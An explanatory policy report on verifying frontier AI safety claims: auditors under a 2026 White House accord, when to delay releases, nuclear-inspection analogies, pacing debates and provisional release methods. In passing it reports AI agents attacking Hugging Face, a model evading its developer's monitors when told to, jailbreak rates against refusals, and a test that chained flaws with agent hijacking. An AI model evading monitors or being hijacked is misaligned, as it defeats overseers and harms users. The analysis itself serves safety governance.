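OpenAI presents its pilots partly as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) It asks each company for four layers of control:

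1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord had no dates until December. Each company has now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline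 for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

### Can a company choose its own auditor?

The accord does not specify who counts as independent or what auditors must test and publish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from a rule requiring accreditation. Her objection is still sound, and the differences between OpenAI's four pilots illustrate it.

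OpenAI responds in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the pilots will help develop them. The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The National Law Review adds that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, while a duty to have controls and independent tests might last longer. These are good reasons not to fix every test in law, but weaker reasons to leave out basic terms such as disclosure of conflicts, which won't go out of date with the next model. Transluce has already promised to document its working conditions using a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

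Companies also choose their auditors and usually pay them, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI still approves the staff Transluce sends. METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring showed that auditors chosen by the company can do useful work. Letting companies choose their auditors is most likely to fail when a bad finding would be very expensive for the company.

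Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, and one works for the certification company UL Solutions, so some of them have an interest in a larger audit industry. The "auditor of auditors" would also supervise their own employers.

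The accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Supporters can point to its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, the comparison with bank supervision is misleading, because bank examiners have legal authority, while embedded evaluators are there by the company's agreement. Being able to publish a bad finding also doesn't give an evaluator the power to block a release.

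### What employees know

Embedded evaluators can examine only what they receive or think to ask for, whereas an employee may know that a record exists and where it is. If 20 people know about a hidden problem and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance, that falls to 40%. If only three people know, the chance is 14% even without that fear, so whistleblowing works best against secrets that involve many people.

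OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. According to 机器之心, the company said that an internal investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that it suspected them of giving confidential material to an outside safety evaluator without following its established procedures. The researchers responded with an open letter. They had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, according to thezvi, and they regard the November pilots as a retreat from Altman's promise.

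Outsiders can't tell from this whether the dismissals were justified. Companies reasonably fear that their secrets will reach rivals, and a rule against unauthorised sharing is normal. But other employees may well conclude that talking to an evaluator is dangerous, whatever the three did.

The law only partly protects safety staff who report serious dangers. California's SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the authority to act. It does not list private evaluators such as METR. Lawmakers could add accredited evaluators, provided the evaluators keep trade secrets confidential.

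An employee could tip off the evaluator without revealing any secrets, for example by telling it to ask for the incident log from a certain week. The evaluator could then request the log openly and report a refusal. Under Apollo's terms, however, if an employee who is not on the approved list gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them.

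## Deciding how long to wait

A regulator can always ask for another interview, another rerun or another month with the transcripts. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through but delays a decision that may well be right. How long to keep checking depends on what would be lost by waiting and how much more the checks would catch.

### Putting numbers on delay

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights and claims that they would give attackers little help. The regulator can allow publication at once, or it can first check the claim for three weeks or for twelve. The expected loss of each option is the average loss over many decisions like this one:

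Expected loss = weekly cost of delay × weeks + chance the claim is false × chance the check misses it × loss + chance it is true × false-alarm rate × cost of wrongly blocking

The inputs here are invented, and losses are in arbitrary units because only their ratios affect the answer. The claim has a 5% chance of being false. Each week of delay loses 5, and acting on a false claim loses 1,000, as much as 200 weeks of delay. The three-week check catches 60% of false claims and the twelve-week check catches 90%. Both wrongly reject 5% of true claims. A wrongful rejection adds eight weeks of delay, a loss of 40, while the developer gets the mistake corrected.

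For the three-week check, the sum is 5 × 3 + 0.05 × 0.40 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 40 = 36.9.

| Option | Cost of delay | Cost of missed false claims | Cost of false alarms | Total | Total if the loss is 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 250 |
| Three-week check | 15 | 20 | 1.9 | 36.9 | 116.9 |
| Twelve-week check | 60 | 5 | 1.9 | 66.9 | 86.9 |

With a loss of 1,000, the short check is best and the long one is worse than no check. With a loss of 5,000, the long check is best. The long check's extra nine weeks cost 45 and catch another 30% of false claims. Since 5% of claims are false, that saves 1.5% of the loss on average, which equals 45 when the loss is 3,000, so the two checks break even there.

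Some of these inputs are easier to estimate than others. A developer can estimate the cost of delay from its sales, though it has a reason to exaggerate. A verifier can measure its detection rate by having colleagues plant false records among true ones, although a real cheat may try something they didn't think of. The 5% and the 1,000 are guesses, because there is no long record of AI claims that later proved true or false, and nobody has seen the catastrophe that the check is meant to prevent.

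The next table changes one input at a time and shows where each option is best.

| Input, with the value used above | Act now | Three-week check | Twelve-week check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the claim is false (5%) | Below 2.8% | 2.8% to 15% | Above 15% |
| Loss (1,000) | Below 563 | 563 to 3,000 | Above 3,000 |
| Weekly cost of delay (5) | Above 9.4 | 1.7 to 9.4 | Below 1.7 |

The guesses can therefore be quite wrong without changing the answer. Two regulators can also disagree about both guesses and reach the same decision, because it depends almost entirely on the product of the guesses. A 1% chance of losing 5,000 leads to the same choice as a 5% chance of losing 1,000. The false-alarm rate matters least here, since it would have to reach 39% before acting now was better than the three-week check.

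The formula treats the chance of a false claim as fixed, but a developer that expects a thorough check has less reason to lie. The formula therefore undervalues long checks, at least when the regulator announces them in advance.

It also leaves out the option of refusing permission altogether. If publication would be worth 5 a week for a year, until a newer model replaced this one, refusing would give up 260 if the claim was true, or 247 on average. Once the loss exceeds about 37,000, the twelve-week check is worse on average than refusing. Above that, no available check is good enough, and the regulator should refuse or look for a less drastic decision.

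### Keeping the choice open

In the formula, waiting is useful only because it catches false claims. Economists have found a more general benefit when one choice is permanent and the other isn't, because a person who waits can still choose either. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally place some restrictions on activities such as building on wild land. Claude Henry independently developed the same idea that year.

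The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that its owner can clear for farming now or later. If the forest contains valuable genetic information, waiting and then preserving it is worth 320. If it doesn't, preserving it is worth only 60. Waiting and then clearing it is worth 140 in either case. If the odds are even and clearing the forest today is worth 200, an owner who had to make a final decision today would clear it, because preserving it forever is worth only 190 on average. An owner who can wait would preserve the forest if it contains the information and clear it if it doesn't, getting either 320 or 140, an average of 230. The difference of 30 between waiting and the best immediate choice is the quasi-option value.

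This argument compares only averages, so it applies even to an owner who is not cautious by temperament. But it holds only if the owner learns something while waiting. The OECD chapter states that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. A regulator who leaves a safety case unread for twelve weeks incurs all the losses from the delay and learns nothing.

The decision-maker must also be able to use what it learns while waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that delaying a decision doesn't automatically create an option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to choose later, a limit on what it can lose and a real decision still to make. If a regulator's power to block a release lapses after 30 days, a twelve-week check will finish too late for the regulator to act on the result.

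Even when these conditions hold, the option may be worth less than people expect. The OECD chapter cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but working out that value in the ordinary way mattered considerably more. An AI regulator would probably also do better to improve its estimate of the loss before refining its estimate of the option's value.

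The argument for waiting is much weaker when waiting also does permanent damage. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. In climate policy, for example, a government that postpones action avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime.

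In AI decisions, delay can often cause irreversible harm too. While a regulator considers a public release, a rival may publish similar weights and make the decision pointless. If the model is good at finding security flaws, attackers may exploit some that it would have helped hospitals fix. Suppose each week of waiting carries a 0.5% chance of a permanent loss of 1,000. That adds 5 to the expected loss from each week of delay and raises the total for the three-week check from 36.9 to 51.9, so acting now becomes slightly better. To justify waiting, a regulator therefore has to estimate the irreversible harm from delay as well as show that the release is irreversible.

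### Stopping as soon as the evidence allows

A check doesn't need to have a fixed length. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how a tester could stop as soon as the results were clear enough, without making more errors than a fixed test would. After each result, the tester updates the likelihood ratio:

Ratio = probability of the results if the claim is false ÷ probability of the results if the claim is true

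The tester rejects the claim when the ratio reaches (1 − miss rate) ÷ false-alarm rate, and accepts it when the ratio falls to miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate). Otherwise, the test continues. With a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, as in the twelve-week check, the limits are 18 and about 0.105.

Suppose an auditor reads randomly chosen records from a training run. An honest developer would have innocent errors in 1% of its records, and a dishonest one would have errors in 10%. Each bad record multiplies the likelihood ratio of dishonesty to honesty by 10 (10% ÷ 1%), and each good one multiplies it by 0.91 (90% ÷ 99%). If the first 24 records are all good, the ratio falls below 0.105 and the developer passes. If two of the first 19 are bad, it rises above 18 and the developer fails. If one of the first 24 is bad, the auditor has to keep reading, and the developer passes after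 48 good records in total if no more errors turn up.

Wald's test needs about 30 records on average for an honest developer, and 79% of honest developers pass after 24. A fixed test with error rates at least as low would need 52. If the twelve-week check consisted of reading 52 records at a steady pace, Wald's test would cut the average delay for an honest developer to about seven weeks. The loss at which the longer check becomes better than the three-week one would then fall from 3,000 to about 1,300.

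The auditor has to set the limits before starting. An auditor who instead checks the result of an ordinary test after every record and stops when it seems suspicious will accuse far more than 5% of honest developers. The auditor also needs to set a maximum length, because the test could run for a long time if a developer's error rate is between the two assumed rates, such as 4%.

Wald's method saves time only when the auditor could collect all the evidence now, and some evidence appears only once a model is in use. For instance, reading test transcripts in a better order wouldn't have revealed the behaviours that Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview missed.

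### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear inspectors face a related timing problem. How quickly they must notice that material is missing depends on how soon a state could turn it into a weapon, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the conversion time. The table combines the conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 glossary with the detection goals in its 2001 glossary.

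| Material | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals apply to the diversion of a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA planned its accounting checks to have a 90% or 20% chance of detecting such a diversion, depending on the level of assurance it wanted, and usually kept false alarms to 5% or less.

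The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the principle behind the goals, that detection time should roughly match conversion time. When the IAEA estimates conversion times, it assumes that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the process and has built the rest of the bomb. The IAEA excludes the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon from its estimates.

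The goal for metal does not meet this principle. If a state takes plutonium metal at a random moment between monthly inspections, the next inspection has a one in three chance of falling within ten days. Even if that inspection has a 90% chance of finding the loss, the chance of detecting it in time is 30%. A state that acts the day after an inspection has almost a month before the next one.

An AI inspector could work out similar times. These assume Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

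| What the cheat starts with | What remains to be done | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A finished dangerous model, stolen or hidden | Load it onto servers | Hours to days |
| A permitted model and 100,000 chips | Retrain it with 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours |
| 100,000 chips and no model | Train one with 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days |
| 7,900 chips and no model | Train one with 10²⁶ FLOP | One year |

The nuclear approach works reasonably well for the last two rows. Inspectors could visit the larger site every two weeks and the smaller one every few months, and still have time to interrupt a run. Visits are useless for the first two rows, because the cheater could finish in a single day or over a weekend. The verifier would need continuous monitoring, or security good enough to stop the theft.

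The nuclear analogy also fails in two other ways. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so it doesn't create the gap in the accounts that stealing plutonium does. AI timescales can also change within months, whereas the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and uranium are the same in both glossaries, 21 years apart. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. An inspection interval based on the previous pace could therefore be almost twice as long as it should be.

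AI also has no inspection agency that can demand entry to facilities. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. It rates mandatory hardware inventories low on feasibility because nobody has the authority to require them. A shared database of public information rates high, since researchers could build it without permission. The IAEA updates its database twice a day, which is fast enough for most purposes, but news reports and shipping records are unlikely to reveal a seven-hour training job.

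The IAEA accepts longer detection times in states where it has already concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material. An AI verification system could easily do the same, with less frequent inspections for developers that have accounted for all their chips.

### Should the whole field slow down?

If AI develops faster than verifiers can work, verifiers could try to work faster, or developers could slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools for slowing the automation of AI research. Their companies believe they may be close to automating this research, and each is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown, which they said the world lacks, but they did not ask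 for a slowdown itself.

The signatories, who included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, disagreed about what to do with such an option. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of their doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. By contrast, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said surviving it would require a coordinated slowdown.

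In September, Amodei went further and argued that companies must slow down. AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had changed Amodei's mind. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

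Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can lie, cheat and attack computers, so researchers have something to study. This argument applies the OECD's condition about learning to a whole industry. Anthropic's experience gives it some support. The Straits Times reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The total doesn't show how many of them were serious.

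The proposed waits vary widely. On 30 November, Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, and that an agency be able to extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

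Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If humans would lose control of AI after six more generations of models, six waits would total 84 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its competitors do. The same calculation gives 360 to 540 days for Amodei's longer wait, which at least approaches the "extra year or two". But people and older models would continue the research during the waits, so the real delay would be shorter in both cases.

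### Competition and lost benefits

Opponents of a slowdown argue that somebody else will build the technology first. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts part of the opponents' argument and calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. But Amodei argues that slowing down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. Amodei also wants to protect the US lead with tighter chip export controls and better defences against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

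How long the United States could wait depends on the size of its lead over China. AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. On that estimate, the United States could wait for a single twelve-week check without losing its lead. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would use up the whole year if they stopped US progress and China did not slow down too. An agreement that included China could allow a wait of several years, or even decades.

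The year is a rough estimate from a group that favours pacing. Still, a faster race might not preserve the lead either. AI Futures Project points out that US companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so China could obtain a powerful model soon after they built it. Slowing down while improving security might then leave the United States further ahead. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the lead is larger than Amodei thinks, and that the weaker part of his case is his unexplained belief that Anthropic can build powerful AI safely and would notice if it couldn't.

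Other opponents of waiting point to the people who would die in the meantime. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal illness who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. In the paper's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without such AI and 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill them. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about 40.

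That result compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, waiting is often best. If the initial risk is low, the best choice is to launch almost immediately. At higher risks, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is shorter when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the danger soon passes. Only an extremely high risk that research can barely reduce would justify never launching.

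The death toll also gives a rough way to judge whether a delay is worthwhile. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's eight billion people die each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, waiting a year would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Using the constant death rate implied by Bostrom's 40-year figure raises this threshold to about 2.5 points. So even counting only people alive today, someone who thinks a year of research would cut the risk from 10% to 5% should wait, while someone who puts the whole risk at 0.5% should not. Bostrom leaves future generations out of the paper, and including them would generally make a longer wait easier to justify.

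Bostrom favours moving quickly at first, then, for many settings of the model, pausing briefly before full deployment. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless condemns Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI. Like Bostrom, AI Futures Project thinks time is worth more late in the process, when more capable AI can help with safety research. But it worries that a government planning to wait for a particular milestone might change its mind, or recognise the milestone only after companies had passed it.

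When a pause begins matters as much as how long it lasts. If it begins just before public release, the model could already have helped build its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait is short, but it begins when training ends.

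## Deciding provisionally while checks continue

A regulator that needs twelve weeks to check a model can make a provisional decision in the meantime, such as allowing limited use. The decision takes effect immediately, and the regulator reviews it when a specified check is complete. It is useful only if somebody can still reverse it and somebody has a reason to finish the check.

| Method | Fixed now | Still open | Review | Usual failure |
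|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary safeguards | Strict protections apply | Whether the model needs them | When testing of its abilities ends | Nobody finishes the testing, or the protections don't work |
| Staged access | A few users get the model | Who else gets it | Before each new stage | Copies escape, or the stage is too short to reveal faults |
| Waiting period | No release before a set date | The whole decision | When the period ends | Time runs out and silence counts as consent |
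| Conditional approval | Release, with a check still owed | Whether approval becomes permanent | When the check is due | The check is late and the approval continues |
| Withheld release | No public release | Internal use, and a later, repaired version | When the developer thinks it has fixed the fault | Outsiders can't tell whether the fault has gone |
| Provisional block | Access stops | Whether the block stands | Within a set time, by a court or agency | The evidence is secret, or copies are already public |

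### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before it had established that the model needed them. The company's policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below that threshold not to need ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it performed unlike any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, because of these results, the company could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3.

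The protections included classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Other measures guarded the weights against theft, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave the network. Anthropic had decided on these protections after releasing 3.7 Sonnet, without waiting for a conclusion about its next model. It wanted them working before a model needed them, and it expected the first version to have faults it would need to find and fix.

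Acting on a doubt makes sense when the precaution costs little. Suppose, in the units of the waiting example, that twelve weeks of running the classifiers costs 12, counting both computing and wrongly refused requests, and that they would prevent 80% of a loss of 1,000. They are worth using if the chance that the model is over the threshold is above 1.5%. A company that waited until the model was more likely than not to be over the threshold would act far too late.

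Anthropic reserved the right to switch the protections off if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding. A developer that already has protections in place gains little by spending months finding out whether it needs them. If it never finds out, users keep getting needless refusals and outsiders never learn how capable the model was.

OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. It treated the system as "High" in biology, the level it uses for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. The company had outlined the extra safeguards a month earlier, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

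### The "Critical" rating and the UK test

In 2026, OpenAI had to make a similar decision about hacking. It rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
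| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out a Critical rating for its coming model, Astra, and pauses internal work that lacks stricter controls |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the rating |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| About 18 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating |
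| 1 December | AISI publishes its results for both models |

OpenAI therefore rated and released GPT-6 Astra about three months before AISI published these results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but the public saw the outcome about two weeks after it. The December results support both ratings, but they came too late to help an outsider decide whether either release was wise.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none of its runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's results put its true success rate above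 78% with 95% confidence, but only for this network.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured the abilities that OpenAI's safeguards must contain. A setup error also made the task easier. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that both models began with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though without any passwords. A real attacker would first have to gain that access, then avoid being stopped by any security team on duty.

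Other evidence is less clear-cut. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the firm's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in its top "Elite" class. GPT-6.2 Astra also left the 15 hardest unsolved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the model breaking out of a well-defended browser and running commands on the machine underneath. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that amounts to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI tightened its controls in August without having to settle that question first, which is the main advantage of a precautionary rating.

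The main weakness of this approach is that the release depends on the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, there would be a 59% chance that at least one would get past Astra, leaving only the classifiers and account monitoring to stop it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to. A safeguard that doesn't work can look the same as one that does until somebody gets through it, so the developer has to keep attacking its own safeguards after the release.

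The precaution hinders honest users. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which has stricter default limits, is less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security tasks.

### Letting some people in first

In the waiting example, a twelve-week check with no release had an expected loss of 66.9, compared with 36.9 for a three-week check and 50 for acting at once. If the developer lets a small group use the model during the twelve-week check, some benefits arrive early, so the loss from delay falls from 5 to 2 a week. But if the claim is false, the group can cause 5% of the full loss before the check ends.

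| During the twelve-week check | Cost of delay | Harm from early access | Cost of missed false claims | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has access | 60 | 0 | 5 | 1.9 | 66.9 |
| Limited release that the developer can recall | 24 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.9 | 33.4 |
| Limited release that nobody can recall | 24 | 50 | Already counted | 1.9 | 75.9 |

The recallable release is better than any of the original options. The last row describes a developer that gives the weights to a few dozen partners, one of whom passes them on. If the claim is false, the full loss of 1,000 occurs regardless of what the check finds, and this possibility adds 50 on average. The total is worse than for publishing at once because the developer also pays for a check that can no longer change the outcome.

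Most limited releases fall between these two rows, because a thief may steal the weights even if the developer keeps them on its own servers. Each percentage point of risk that the release becomes permanent adds 0.425 to the total. At a risk of about 8%, the limited release is no better than a three-week check with nobody inside.

Limited access also makes thorough checking more attractive. If a small group could use the model during either check, with the same 5% exposure, the three-week check would cost 30.4 and still be slightly better than the twelve-week check. But the twelve-week check would be the better choice for any loss above 1,200, rather than above 3,000.

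OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, by user and by ability. A limited set of organisations got it on 3 September and paying customers got it over the following days, according to *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* in The Indian Express. OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Anthropic had done something similar with its Mythos models.

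A stage of a few days can't reveal much. Suppose a serious fault appears once in 100,000 sessions, and 100 organisations each run 20 sessions a day. They have a 6% chance of encountering it in three days and an 81% chance in twelve weeks. They would also have to notice it. Trusted users doing ordinary work may never try what an attacker would.

That is a reason to keep professional testers at work after the release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT agent in 2025 and continued attacking it after it became public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate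 the user on other websites. OpenAI ran the product on its own servers, so it could fix the flaws for every user at once.

A limited release can also expand without a new decision. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. The weights had not changed, but checking how the model answers requests might reveal little about how it behaves when working unattended all night. Permission for a stage should therefore specify what the model may be used for as well as who may use it.

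A stage is worth extending only for so long. Free, downloadable models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap holds, a developer that restricts a model for a year will spend about half that time withholding an ability that anyone can download elsewhere. AISI, which made the estimate, cautions that it does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps of spring 2026.

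### Waiting periods

US merger law shows how a compulsory wait can work. El Paso Natural Gas bought a competitor in 1957, and the government needed 17 years of litigation to undo the purchase. Since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the antitrust agencies first and usually wait 30 days before completing it. If an agency asks for more documents, the companies generally have to wait another 30 days after supplying them. An agency that still objects has to ask a court to stop the deal.

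The rule about documents is worth copying. With a fixed deadline, a prover can use up the verifier's time by answering slowly, but under the merger rule it delays only itself. The rule that a merger goes ahead if the agency does nothing is harder to copy. It is tolerable for mergers because a court can still break up the company, however painfully, but nobody can recall published weights. For a hosted model, silence could reasonably count as consent. For weights, it should extend the wait at least once, with a final deadline so that an understaffed agency can't block a developer just by ignoring it.

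The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June 2026, does not impose a waiting period. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using classified tests of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

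The 30-day period comes before the partners get access, and the order sets no interval between their access and a public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the framework. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The order expressly rules out any reading that would create compulsory licensing, and it does not specify what happens if the government finds a problem.

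BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. In the waiting example, the twelve-week check would have fit within 90 days. Only the three-week check fits within 30 days, and neither fits within 14.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but points to the system it creates, including the classified tests. That system could be useful if Congress later made the review compulsory. For now, a developer that expects bad results can decline to take part.

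### Approval with a check still owed

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases before the evidence is complete. Under its accelerated approval programme, it can approve a drug based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or better.

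Patients have received some valuable drugs years earlier as a result, but companies have often been slow to finish the trials. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general counted 104 applications with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 of which had at least one trial past its original completion date. In *JAMA* in 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported on 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 63% had regular approval and 22% were off the market for that use. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial.

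A provisional approval can also last for years after a failed trial. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

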